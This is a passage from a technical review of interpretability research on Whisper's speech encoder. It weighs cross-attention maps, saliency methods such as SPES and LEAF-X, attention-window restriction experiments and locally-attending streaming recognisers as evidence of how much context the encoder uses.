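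The attention peaks indicate that the encoder keeps the information needed for a word close to the time when the speaker says it, which is a modest form of locality. They are also evidence against the idea that the decoder writes stock phrases regardless of the sound. They are little help in determining whether the prefix helps settle ambiguous words, because cross-attention weights sum to one however much the decoder relies on the audio. Diffuse attention for a comma might mean that the decoder is using rhythm over a long stretch of audio, or equally that it is predicting the comma from the preceding text and spreading its unused attention around.

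As in the encoder, individual heads differ greatly. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) used each of the 384 cross-attention heads in Whisper medium to predict when each word ends. For each recording, they found the head whose predictions best matched the correct times. In 72% of recordings, the best head was one of the same twenty, so most of the 384 are of little use for timing. Some of the best heads were not near the output.

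The table gives their F₁ scores on TIMIT, a collection of read sentences with hand-marked speech sounds. F₁ combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. A prediction counts as correct if it is within the stated tolerance of a true boundary.

| Source of the word timings | Text units | 50 ms | 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the token's score | Word pieces | 63.2 | 86.6 |
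| Average of heads, upper half of layers | Word pieces | 64.0 | 87.6 |
| Best single head | Word pieces | 76.0 | 93.4 |
| Ten heads with concentrated attention | Characters | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| Best single head | Characters | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| Montreal Forced Aligner, a dedicated alignment tool | Phones | 91.0 | 98.0 |

The scores for the best single head are inflated, because Yeh and colleagues used the correct answers to choose it. They chose the ten concentrated heads without using those answers. Those heads also did better because the researchers fed the finished transcript back to the decoder letter by letter, which gives finer timings than whole words do. Averaging heads and taking gradients both blurred the timing, so a blurry token-to-audio map does not mean that the decoder lacks precise information about when a word occurs.

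Ranjan and colleagues found a similar effect with rollout on Whisper large-v3. When they stopped giving extra weight to concentrated heads, their score for matching the true word times dropped from 0.72 to 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1. The map also appeared less faithful in a deletion test.

All of these token-to-audio maps assume that each encoder position represents the sound at the corresponding time. This assumption is needed to label a peak at position 110 as "2.2 seconds", and Ranjan and colleagues convert positions to times this way. But the encoder mixes context, so a position can also carry information about sound from other times. Sharp cross-attention therefore cannot support the claim that encoder vectors depend only on nearby sound.

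### Which parts of a speech sound matter

A saliency map over the spectrogram avoids that assumption because it is made by perturbing the sound itself. In *Echoes of Phonetics* (Interspeech 2025), Fucci, Gaido and colleagues used SPES, their spectrogram-masking method, to find out which features of individual speech sounds a recogniser relies on. They again tested their own system rather than Whisper. Their system has a Conformer encoder, a Transformer variant that adds a convolution to every layer.

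The study used 450 TIMIT sentences, each read by seven speakers, and kept the 2,191 recordings that the model transcribed without error. For each word, it retained the 3% of spectrogram cells with the highest saliency. It then measured how much of each speech sound's duration contained a retained cell and checked whether those cells fell on the frequencies that phoneticians consider distinctive.

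Vowels had salient cells through nearly their whole duration. The retained cells covered the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, in 71% of men's vowels and 65% of women's, and the second formant in 74% and 72%. These two formants largely determine which vowel a listener hears. There was no comparison with chance, but the fourth formant, which matters much less, provides a rough baseline with a match of only 29%.

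Results for consonants depended on how distinctive the sound was. Fricatives are made by forcing air through a narrow gap. The fricative "sh" has a clear concentration of energy, and salient cells matched its peak about 75% of the time. The noise of "f" is spread over many frequencies, and salient cells matched its peak only 20% of the time for men and 8% for women. For plosives such as "t", "k" and "p", saliency was higher in the release of air than in the closure before it. Salient cells matched the main frequency of the burst 70% to 79% of the time for "t" and "k", but only 22% for "p".

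The study supports the acoustic part of the claim in a limited sense. For correctly recognised words, the whole system relies on many of the cues that human listeners use. The study doesn't show whether the encoder does this work, because a spectrogram map covers both networks. It also doesn't test locality, because Fucci and colleagues examined only the cells within each sound's own time span. They would not have counted a strong effect of "chicken" on a later word. Context might be expected to help with "f" and "p", where the match was poor. The researchers suggest that the model compensates with other cues, but they did not look for them in the surrounding words.

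Fucci and colleagues expect other models and languages to give similar results because most current systems have similar architectures. Two differences make this less certain for Whisper. Each convolution in their encoder covers 31 neighbouring vectors, about 1.2 seconds of sound, so the architecture favours local processing more than Whisper's does. They also trained their encoder with an extra objective, predicting the text by itself, whereas Whisper's encoder learns only through the decoder.

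The nearest evidence from Whisper comes from EllenaR, who listened to the clips that most strongly activated individual neurons in the feed-forward networks of Whisper tiny. Of the first 50 neurons she labelled in the third encoder layer, 37 responded most strongly to particular speech sounds or short combinations of them, two to noise, and one to a microphone switching on. She could not label the other ten. This is consistent with the encoder processing acoustics, although some neurons also responded to other sounds at lower levels of activation. In the fourth and last layer, her examples include a neuron that responded to "said" and another that responded to "way" or "wait". These neurons may detect words or only sequences of sounds, and the clips alone are not enough to tell which.

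## How well attention maps track what speech models use

Relevance maps and cross-attention plots are informative about Whisper only if the model relies on the positions it attends to. Researchers working on text debated this assumption in 2019, using networks much simpler than Whisper.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks to classify texts, answer questions and compare sentences. Each network read the text in both directions, produced one vector per word, and used a single attention layer to combine the vectors into a prediction. If attention explained the prediction, words with large attention weights should also matter by other measures. They therefore compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by how much the prediction changed when they left a word out. The average rank correlation (1 for identical rankings,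 0 for no relationship) ranged from 0.05 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the measure.

In another test, the attention weights were changed while the rest of the network was kept fixed. In a negative film review, the network's attention was highest on the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the output the same. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

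When they used an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that agreement had been poor with the recurrent encoder because it can mix information about any word into any vector. A large weight on the vector for "was" then need not mean that the word "was" matters. This comparison is directly relevant to Whisper because its encoder can mix information in the same way.

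Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They proposed four tests:

- They trained networks with uniform attention. For classifying news articles, the F₁ score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly mattered there and could not explain much. For detecting diabetes from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
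- They trained eight networks from different random starting points. On some of the hospital records, attention varied a good deal from one network to the next, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable.
- They used the attention weights of a trained network to guide a simpler one that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simple network scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.863 with uniform weights.
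- They trained a network to imitate the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. It scored as well as the original on film reviews, but its weights were a poor guide for the simple network, which scored only 0.700 with them.

The trained attention weights therefore contained real information about which words matter, although another network could make the same predictions with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that researchers should test attention in each setting.

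Neither study tested a model that generates a sequence of tokens. Whisper would fail with uniform cross-attention, since every token would receive the same average of all 1,500 encoder positions. But it is still uncertain whether its cross-attention weights identify the sounds the model uses to predict each token.

### Cross-attention and measured importance in speech

Papi and colleagues tested this by comparing cross-attention with SPES saliency maps, which record how much a prediction changes when parts of the spectrogram or encoder output are masked. They did not use Whisper, because they wanted full knowledge of the training data. Their base model has 125 million parameters and was trained on about 3,000 hours of English. Two larger models, with 474 and 878 million parameters, were trained on more than 150,000 hours of English and Italian and can also translate between the two. All three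 models have a Conformer encoder and a Transformer decoder.

The test recordings came from European Parliament debates. On the English recordings, the models had word error rates of 9.5% to 11.7%, compared with 10.6% for Whisper. On the Italian recordings, the two larger models had word error rates of about 22%, compared with 9% for Whisper.

Attention has no frequency dimension, so Papi and colleagues reduced each spectrogram saliency map to one score per encoder position by keeping the highest value in each 40-millisecond window. They then computed the Pearson correlation between attention and saliency over all pairs of tokens and positions in a recording.

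Single heads matched the spectrogram map poorly. In the first two decoder layers of the base model, their correlations with it were between −0.02 and 0.17, and the best of all 48 heads reached 0.52. Averaging the eight heads of the last layer gave 0.588, the highest value for this model. But for word timing, Yeh and colleagues found that the best single heads of Whisper medium did much better than averages. A head can mark exactly when a word ends without covering all the sound that the decoder used to recognise it.

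The table gives the correlations for speech recognition with attention averaged over all heads and layers, along with their squares.

| Model and language | Spectrogram saliency: r | r² | Encoder-output saliency: r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, English | 0.577 | 0.33 | 0.752 | 0.57 |
| Small, English | 0.633 | 0.40 | 0.706 | 0.50 |
| Large, English | 0.621 | 0.39 | 0.718 | 0.52 |
| Small, Italian | 0.485 | 0.24 | 0.519 | 0.27 |

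The large model's attention maps had a correlation of 0.492 with spectrogram saliency for Italian recognition. For translation, where word order can change, the correlation was 0.54 to 0.55 for the two larger models.

Papi and colleagues treat these correlations as shares, concluding that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance and 52% to 75% of the encoder output's relevance. But the share of variance in one map that a linear function of the other can predict is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter, not half. For recognition by the two larger models, the squared correlation for the spectrogram maps is 0.24 to 0.40, so a linear function of attention cannot predict most of the variance in measured importance.

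Even the squared correlation does not measure the share of relevance that an attention map captures. Suppose that Whisper relies equally on the sounds of "lice" and "chicken" when it writes the last word of "we had chicken with white lice". The true relevance map then has the value 1 at 40 of the recording's 200 positions and 0 at the rest. An attention map that marks only the 20 positions of "lice" misses half of the relevance, yet its correlation with the true map is 0.67, or 0.44 when squared.

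Now suppose that Whisper relies only on "lice", and that the attention map marks the right place but is three times too wide. The map covers everything Whisper uses, but its correlation with the true map is only 0.51. Both this value and the previous one are close to what Papi and colleagues measured. So we can't tell from their correlations whether cross-attention misses distant context or is merely blurry, and these two failures have very different implications for the claim about Whisper's encoder.

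### Estimating how much the encoder mixes

The gap between the two sets of correlations gives a rough estimate of context mixing. Attention should match both saliency maps about equally well if the encoder does no mixing, but mixing should make it match the encoder-output map better, because the spectrogram map also highlights sounds that the encoder has copied to other positions.

Cross-attention correlated better with the encoder-output map than with the input map for every model, by 0.03 to 0.18. Papi and colleagues put the influence of context mixing at 6.6% to 16.7%. The lower figure is the gap between the two correlations for the small model on Italian, divided by the encoder-output correlation. The same calculation gives 23% for the base model, which is outside their range.

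The estimate also depends heavily on how the two maps are made. On development recordings, the base model's attention had a correlation of 0.572 with the spectrogram map when the researchers took the maximum in each window, and 0.459 when they took the average. Its correlation with the encoder-output map was 0.746 when they masked each vector with probability 0.7, and 0.543 when they used 0.1. Depending on these choices, the gap between the two correlations could be anything from −0.03 to 0.29. The researchers chose the settings with the best deletion scores, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the remaining gap comes from mixing alone.

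The gap also doesn't show how far information travels. Mixing between sounds a tenth of a second apart would produce a gap too, and the convolutions in these encoders blend neighbouring vectors in every layer, so the result isn't evidence that the encoder carries information from one end of a sentence to the other. It is good evidence that positions in such encoders don't correspond exactly to moments in the recording, although token-to-audio maps assume they do. The size of the gap in Whisper could be quite different, because its encoder is not a Conformer.

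### What attention misses when one deletes sound

Papi and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing the highest-ranked parts of the spectrogram first. For the base model, cross-attention scored 41.2 out of 100, the SPES map with one score per position scored 52.9, and the full SPES map scored 91.3.

Most of the difference between 41.2 and 91.3 comes from frequency. Saliency was concentrated in particular bands, typically below 2,000 hertz, which no attention map can show. The test also favours maps with a frequency dimension. With a map over time alone, each step removes 5% of the frames, and if each step destroyed 5% of the words, the score would be 50. With a map that also covers frequency, the first few steps can remove the most important frequencies of every word, which may damage the whole sentence.

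It is fairer to compare attention with the SPES map at the same resolution, where the difference is 11.7 points. Part of this difference may come from SPES's advantage in any test based on masking. Cross-attention thus seems to be a moderately good guide to *when* the important sounds occur.

An attention map can still mislead in individual cases. When the large model translated an English sentence into Italian, the first two words, "È solo", attended weakly to a stretch of audio that had no relevance in either saliency map. The model attended to audio it didn't use, so a faint patch far from a word in an attention plot doesn't by itself show that the model draws on distant context.

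### LEAF-X, a map for Whisper large-v3

Raw cross-attention is a weak baseline, and a more careful combination of attention weights might track the model's behavior more closely. Ranjan and colleagues tried this on Whisper large-v3 with a version of rollout called LEAF-X. The full method works on the decoder's cross-attention in four steps.

It first multiplies each attention weight by the absolute value of the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that weight. Chefer and colleagues' rules discard negative values at this point, while LEAF-X keeps them as positive relevance. Next, it computes the entropy H of each head and weights the head by

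$$w = \left(1 - \frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here T is the number of positions, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favors concentrated heads. A head that attends to a single position gets a weight of 1, and a head with uniform attention gets 0. The third step combines the layers by rollout.

In the last step, LEAF-X disables the cross-attention of one decoder layer at a time and measures how much the token's probability drops. Layers with a larger effect get more weight in the final map. This step intervenes on the model, but it tests whole layers rather than individual positions. For large-v3 it requires up to 32 extra runs per token.

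Ranjan and colleagues compared LEAF-X with seven other methods on LibriSpeech. The table shows five of them. LIME masks parts of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one. SaCo is another gradient-weighted rollout. Infidelity is the mismatch between the changes a map predicts and the changes that occur when the input is perturbed. The researchers normalised all scores to a 0–1 scale.

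| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Overlap with word timings (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Masking stretches of audio | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Raw cross-attention | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
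| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The deletion scores vary by an estimated 0.03 to 0.07 between runs. LEAF-X's advantage over raw attention is well outside this range, but its advantage over SaCo is not. Raw attention did at least as well as the masking baseline. This is compatible with Papi and colleagues' finding that masking gives the better map, because the baseline here blanks out contiguous stretches of audio, whereas SPES masks thousands of random combinations of small patches. Ranjan and colleagues did not test SPES.

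Removing only the intervention on layers raised the deletion score from 0.45 to 0.48, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing only the entropy weighting instead raised it to 0.57, about as poor as raw attention. Most of the improvement therefore depends on entropy weighting, which gives more weight to heads whose attention is concentrated.

### Scores that reward locality

Two features of the method make it circular to cite a map such as LEAF-X as evidence that Whisper draws each word from the sound at the moment it is spoken.

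Ranjan and colleagues score a map by its overlap with word timings. They take the highest-ranked frames for a token and divide the number that fall within the spoken word by the number that are in the word, the highest-ranked set, or both. Suppose Whisper relies equally on "chicken" and "lice" to produce "lice", and each word is 20 frames long. A correct map would split the 20 highest-ranked frames evenly between the two words and score 10/30, or 0.33. An incorrect map that marked only "lice" would score 1. A researcher who picks the method with the best overlap will therefore pick the one that makes the model look most local, even if the model also relies on other words.

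The overlap is the goal for someone who wants word timings, so it is a problem only when the resulting map is used as evidence about how the model works.

The other feature, entropy weighting, reduces the influence of heads that spread their attention widely. In the earlier example of four heads confined to 21 positions and two heads spread over all 500 positions of speech, the positions outside the band held 32% of the average attention. With entropy weighting and τ = 1, their share would fall to 11%. The method is therefore biased against information that the model gathers by spreading attention over a long stretch of audio, such as the pitch of a voice or the level of background noise. It is not biased against all long-range attention, because a head that focuses on a single distant word would keep its full weight. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their sparsity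 score, which they say "is partly aligned with" the entropy-weighted design.

The deletion and infidelity scores don't depend on word timings, so they avoid this circularity. Their improvement suggests that concentrated heads carry more of what a token depends on. But LEAF-X, like other token-to-audio maps built from cross-attention, cannot show how local the encoder is.

A high stability score is weaker evidence than it might seem that an attention map tracks what a model uses. In *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, Won (2026) studied a fake-speech detector in which six groups of acoustic features attend to 13 layers of a pretrained speech encoder. The attention map hardly changed when Won resampled the data, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Won then removed one layer at a time from the attention and measured the change in the detector's error rate.

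For recordings an attacker had replayed through a loudspeaker, layers with more attention also mattered more, with a correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with only 13 layers. An attention map can be almost perfectly reproducible and still be a poor guide to what the model uses, and how well it works as a guide can differ between two tasks the same model performs.

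### The measurements are imperfect too

Defenders of attention can reply that the measurements used to judge it are flawed. Jain and Wallace warned against treating gradients or the effect of leaving out a word as the "ground truth". In speech, masking creates sounds that no speaker would produce. Silencing a few hundredths of a second in the middle of a word can create the brief gap that normally marks a "t" or a "k", so the prediction may change because of the new cue rather than the missing sound. Ranjan and colleagues also note that naive masking can break the continuity of speech.

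This objection is weaker for Papi and colleagues' spectrogram maps because the model was trained on similar blanks. It applies more to the encoder-output maps, since a decoder does not normally receive whole encoder vectors set to zero. The deletion test can't settle the matter because it also relies on masking.

For text, there is some evidence that flawed measurements don't fully explain why attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace found that importance scores from gradients and from leaving out words usually agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. If both were mostly noise, they should have disagreed with each other too. Papi and colleagues used only one kind of reference, so their results can't be checked this way. A low correlation between attention and saliency shows that at least one of the maps is inaccurate,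 but some of the error may be in the saliency map.

When Whisper's cross-attention peaks at the right word, the peak agrees with word timings and, roughly, with masking, so it is reasonable to believe that the decoder uses sound from around that time. A distant word's absence from an attention map is much weaker evidence that the word is unused, because every method discussed so far can miss information that is spread out, duplicated or already mixed into other positions.

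### Where the information is and what it is

Even if someone solved all these problems, a perfectly faithful map would show only where in the recording the relevant information is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this limit with an image classifier that recognises the northern flicker, a woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the classifier used their colour, their shape or both.

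*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) similarly argues that saliency maps can help identify the parts of an image that a classifier ignores, but do not show how it uses the rest.

Achtibat and colleagues address this by adding information from inside the network. They divide the relevance among the network's internal channels, then collect example images in which a given channel contributed most to the prediction. For one channel, the examples all showed fur. They select examples by contribution because the network does not always use a channel in the images that activate it most strongly. EllenaR chose clips by activation when she labelled neurons in Whisper tiny, so a neuron that responds to "said" may not contribute much to the transcript.

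In the "white lice" recording, a faithful map might show that Whisper wrote "rice" entirely because of positions 100 to 119. The map would be the same whether the encoder misidentified the first consonant (an acoustic error) or could not identify it clearly and favored "rice" because that word is more common (a linguistic error).

A map that also highlighted "chicken" would be equally ambiguous. The encoder could have used that word to learn how the speaker pronounces certain sounds, or as a clue that the speaker said "rice", since people often eat the two together.

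## Restricting what the encoder can attend to

If Whisper's encoder needs only nearby sound, it should still work when it can attend only to that sound. EllenaR tested this on Whisper tiny by masking the attention scores before the softmax, so that each encoder position could attend only to the k nearest positions on either side. She also replaced short stretches of the encoder output with the output for silence and checked which words disappeared. Both tests change the model's computation directly, so they avoid the assumptions behind attention maps, but she shows results for only one short clip.

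### Narrowing the window

The clip comes from *Hot Ones*, an interview show in which celebrities eat increasingly spicy chicken wings. Without restrictions, Whisper tiny transcribes it as 14 words that describe the show. The table shows how this transcript changes as the window shrinks. The third column is the window size multiplied by four, the number of encoder layers in the model.

| k | Window per side | Reach per side after four layers | Change in the transcript |
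|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 s | 8 s | Three words wrong; two short sentences added |
| 75 | 1.5 s | 6 s | Opening words "hot ones" missing; six other errors; a sentence added |
| 50 | 1 s | 4 s | Opening missing; second half becomes "what leading, what leading, what are we" |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | Only "I'm joined today" |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | Empty |

EllenaR writes in the heading for this experiment that restricting the window has "minimal effects on performance", and she calls the transcript at k = 75 reasonably accurate. That overstates its accuracy, because it has eight errors in 14 words, not counting the added sentence. Neel Nanda took the errors at k = 75 as evidence that some heads use sound from further away, which fits the one or two non-local heads per layer that EllenaR mentioned.

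The added text is harder to interpret. In the k = 100 transcript the speaker gives his name as "Shana Evans", and in the k = 75 transcript as "Shannon". The host of *Hot Ones* is Sean Evans, so the restricted model may have transcribed real speech that the unrestricted model left out. EllenaR gives no reference transcript to check this against.

The silent padding after the speech could also be responsible. Whisper writes extra words when it transcribes short audio without padding, and when Lee and colleagues deleted those words, the error rate was close to the rate with full padding. A narrow window cuts most of the padding off from the speech, so it might also produce extra text, even if the encoder had all the context it needed for the spoken words.

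The failures at small k don't prove that the encoder needs distant sound, either. Suppose a head normally spreads its weight evenly over 500 positions of speech. With k = 10 it must put the same total weight on 21 positions, so each gets about 24 times as much weight. Later layers never received such output during training, and the transcript could fail for that reason alone.

### Local attention without local information

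Stacked layers can relay information beyond the window of any one layer, so even a perfect transcript at k = 75 would not have shown that the encoder's information is local. At k = 75, the four layers of Whisper tiny reach six seconds on either side, and the 32 layers of large-v3 would reach 48 seconds, longer than the entire input.

In the "white lice" recording, the position in the middle of "lice" is 50 positions after the end of "chicken". With k = 75, it can attend to "chicken" directly. With k = 20, information from "chicken" can still reach it through three layers. "Chicken" is out of reach only with k = 10, and EllenaR's transcript was empty at that setting. Every window that left most of her sentence intact would still have let the encoder use context from elsewhere in a short sentence.

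### Cutting out stretches of the encoder output

In her other test, EllenaR let the encoder process the clip normally and then overwrote part of its output with the vectors it produces for silence at the same positions. Overwriting the first 50 positions, or one second, removed "hot ones" from the transcript. Overwriting 25 positions, from 3 to 3.5 seconds, removed "hot questions" and also the word before it, "answer", which she does not mention. The three words probably take longer than half a second to say, so the removal was less precise than it looks.

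The test is good evidence that the decoder gets a word mainly from the encoder positions near when the speaker says it. The other positions evidently did not hold enough information to restore the missing words. But the test does not show what else the overwritten positions contained. If the encoder had copied information about "chicken" into the positions for "lice", overwriting them would still remove only "lice". Vectors for silence are also evidence that nobody was speaking, so the decoder might omit a word it would otherwise have guessed from the text.

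Cho, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Stride-k Subsampling*, removed far more of the encoder output, but evenly, keeping only every second, third or fourth position. They did not retrain the model. On read speech, the word error rate of Whisper large was 4.31% with all positions, 4.30% with every second one, 4.69% with every third and 5.47% with every fourth. The error rate of Whisper tiny rose more, from 8.86% with all positions to 16.57% with every fourth.

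Deleting two of every three vectors before the attention layers, instead of after them, raised the error rate of Whisper large to 16.20%, although the remaining vectors still covered all of the sound. This suggests that attention copies information about each sound into neighbouring positions. The comparison is imperfect, because deleting the vectors earlier also makes the speech pass three times as fast from one position to the next.

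Cho and colleagues also found that the similarity between vectors at nearby positions fell over the first two steps and then levelled off. They conclude that the encoder spreads information over a wider neighbourhood than purely local processing would. Their measurements extend only five positions, or a tenth of a second, so this neighbourhood could still be shorter than a word. Together with EllenaR's test, their results suggest that the encoder output can survive gaps of a few hundredths of a second but not of half a second.

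### Measuring the effective context

Removing distant sound from a recording can show how much of the sound a vector depends on. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, distinguish the context a model can access from its *effective context*, the part that measurably changes its vectors. They measured effective context by cutting the recording down to a window around one position and comparing the vector there with the vector from the full recording. Unlike an attention mask, this limits how much of the recording can affect the vector, however many layers the model has.

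Meng and colleagues applied the method to HuBERT, a speech encoder trained to predict masked stretches of recordings without transcripts. A simple classifier could identify phones (individual speech sounds) from HuBERT's vectors about as well with a two-second window as with the whole recording, which lasted 7.8 seconds on average. The vectors changed little once the window reached four seconds, so they put the effective context at about two seconds on either side.

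Their other method measures how strongly a tiny change in the input frame at time τ affects the vector at time t:

$$s(t,\tau) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_\tau} \right\rVert_F$$

Here h is the vector, x is the input frame, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives. They used this measure to compare three six-layer Transformers they had trained to track pitch, classify phones and classify words. Influence fell quickly with distance in all three. The pitch model had the narrowest effective context and the word model the widest, although all three had the same architecture. The upper layers of HuBERT resembled the phone model and used much less context than the word model.

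These results count against the assumption that a Transformer uses all the sound it can attend to. They give less support to the idea that context stops at the word. Two seconds is short compared with Whisper's 30-second window, but "chicken" is only about 1.2 seconds before "lice". Meng and colleagues left Whisper to future work, and it could use more or less context than HuBERT. Whisper is trained to output words, and word targets went with wider context in their experiment, but its decoder can combine sounds into words, so its encoder may need less.

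A vector can depend on distant sounds without recording which sounds they were. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined this in HuBERT and two similar encoders. They used the fact that differences between vectors behave like phonetic features. For example, taking the vector for "b", subtracting the one for "d" and adding the one for "t" gives a vector close to the one for "p". They found that a single vector supports this arithmetic for the current phone and for the phones immediately before and after it. In WavLM, which gave the clearest results, the success rate was near zero for phones two positions away.

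The arithmetic would miss information stored in a more complicated form, but whatever affects a vector from one or two seconds away is probably not a simple record of the phones there. It could be the speaker's voice, the background noise or a clue about which words are likely. Which of these it is matters a great deal for understanding how Whisper divides the work between its encoder and decoder.

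### Models trained with limited attention

A model may fail with a restricted window because it was not trained with one, so several groups have trained encoders under the restriction. Most wanted live transcription, for which an encoder that needs the whole recording is too slow.

In *WhisperKit*, Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) modified Whisper large-v3-turbo by dividing its 30-second window into blocks and allowing the encoder to attend only within a block. They then trained the encoder to work under this restriction by self-distillation, with the original model as the teacher. Information can't cross a block boundary in any number of layers, so the block length strictly limits context. The table gives the word error rates they report on LibriSpeech and on recordings of company earnings calls.

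| Encoder attention | LibriSpeech | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.93% | 11.55% |
| 15-second blocks | 2.25% | 12.85% |
| 10-second blocks | 3.39% | 13.86% |
| 5-second blocks | 25.58% | 39.75% |
| 5-second blocks, with access to earlier blocks | 2.32% | 12.89% |

The result for 15-second blocks on LibriSpeech is little evidence about context between words, because the average test recording lasts only 7.4 seconds. Most recordings fit into the first block, so the mask only separates the speech from the silence after it. The earnings calls are a better test, and the error rate on them rose by 1.3 percentage points.

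With 5-second blocks, an average LibriSpeech recording crosses one boundary. Garbling one word out of about 20 at that boundary would add roughly five points to the error rate, far less than the increase of almost 24. Access to earlier blocks nearly eliminated this increase. The retrained encoder therefore depends on earlier sound, although the error rates don't show whether it uses that sound to recognise words or to process the silence that follows.

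A Whisper encoder can be retrained to work with less than five seconds of context. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a multimodal model that started from the encoder of Whisper large-v3 and limited its attention to 2-second blocks. After extensive further training, the model had error rates of 1.8% and 3.4% on the easier and harder test sets of LibriSpeech, a corpus of read speech, compared with 1.8% and 3.6% for Whisper large-v3. In the "white lice" recording, a block boundary would fall at 2.0 seconds, exactly where "lice" begins, so the encoder could not bring any information about "chicken" or even "white" into the vectors for "lice".

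The Qwen model has a large language model in place of Whisper's decoder, and this can supply the missing context. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of compensation in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, using a recogniser that has no text decoder and predicts directly from the encoder. With full context, its error rate was 5.00%, and adding a separate language model lowered it to 3.88%. With only 0.3 seconds of context, the rate was 40.83% without the language model and 18.05% with it. With about 4.8 seconds or more, error rates were much closer to those with full context.

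Knowledge of text can thus replace some, but not all, of what an encoder gets from distant sound. Part of the loss at 0.3 seconds must come from cutting words in two. Zeineldeen and colleagues suggest that a short window may also weaken the language modeling that the encoder has learned, which would be another reason why the language model helps most at 0.3 seconds.

The speech recogniser in *Moonshine v2* (Kudlur, King and colleagues, 2026) has local attention from the start of training. Each encoder layer can attend to the previous 16 positions, or 320 milliseconds. Only the first two and last two layers can also attend to the next four positions, so the whole encoder uses at most 320 milliseconds of future sound. The largest version has 14 layers, so it can use about 4.5 seconds of past sound. Its error rate is 2.08% on the easier LibriSpeech test set and 5.00% on the harder one. Across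 eight datasets, the three versions have average error rates of 12.01%, 7.84% and 6.65%, from smallest to largest.

Kudlur and colleagues consider the largest version of their model comparable to Whisper large-v3, which has about six times as many parameters. They still say that full attention helps resolve ambiguous sounds by using distant words. In their model, the decoder may do much of this, as it can attend to the entire encoder output and has more parameters than the encoder.

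The encoder in *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) can attend to the previous 15 seconds in each layer but to nothing later, and the decoder waits for a set delay before it outputs text. The model's average error rate on short English recordings is 8.47% with a delay of 480 milliseconds and 7.72% with a delay of 2.4 seconds, compared with 8.39% for Whisper. An encoder evidently does not need to attend to later sound if the decoder receives that sound before choosing the word.

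Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026) tested the most extreme restriction in *Do We Really Need Self-Attention for Streaming Automatic Speech Recognition?*. They trained a Conformer on separate chunks of 1.28 seconds and found that its attention was concentrated near the diagonal. Without retraining, they then limited each position to three neighbours on either side, or 120 milliseconds. The error rate rose from 3.36% to 3.84% on the easier LibriSpeech test set and from 8.91% to 9.96% on the harder one. With two neighbours, the rates were 4.17% and 10.81%. A new model trained without any self-attention had rates of 3.62% and 9.62%.

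This does not mean that Whisper could do without self-attention. The convolution in each Conformer layer covers 31 positions, almost the entire chunk, so it can carry information across the chunk when attention does not. Whisper's encoder layers have no such alternative. The study is still a useful warning about attention maps, because a Conformer's map can have a strong diagonal even when convolution, which the map leaves out, is mixing information across positions.

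All of these systems show that local attention can suffice for accurate transcription, but they do not show that the original Whisper relies only on local attention. Training under a restriction can lead an encoder and decoder to divide the work differently, and a model with long-range attention may use it even if another model transcribes accurately without it.

### Encoders that move information through time

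Training can also push an encoder in the opposite direction. *Aligner-Encoders* (Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser whose decoder has no cross-attention. The decoder must predict the first token from the first encoder position, the second from the second, and so on. If each word of "we had chicken with white lice" were one token, the encoder would have to move the information about "lice", which is spoken two seconds into the recording, to position six.

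Their 17-layer encoder learned to do this from transcripts alone. Its error rates on the two LibriSpeech test sets were 2.3% and 5.1%, compared with 2.4% and 5.5% for a model with cross-attention and the same size encoder. In the head they plotted, attention in layer 4 was highly diagonal, much like the band in EllenaR's map of Whisper. In layers 14 and 15, the attention of the first few positions ran through the entire recording, one position per token. When Stooke and colleagues played the audio backwards but kept the text in normal order, the encoder learned to reverse the sequence.

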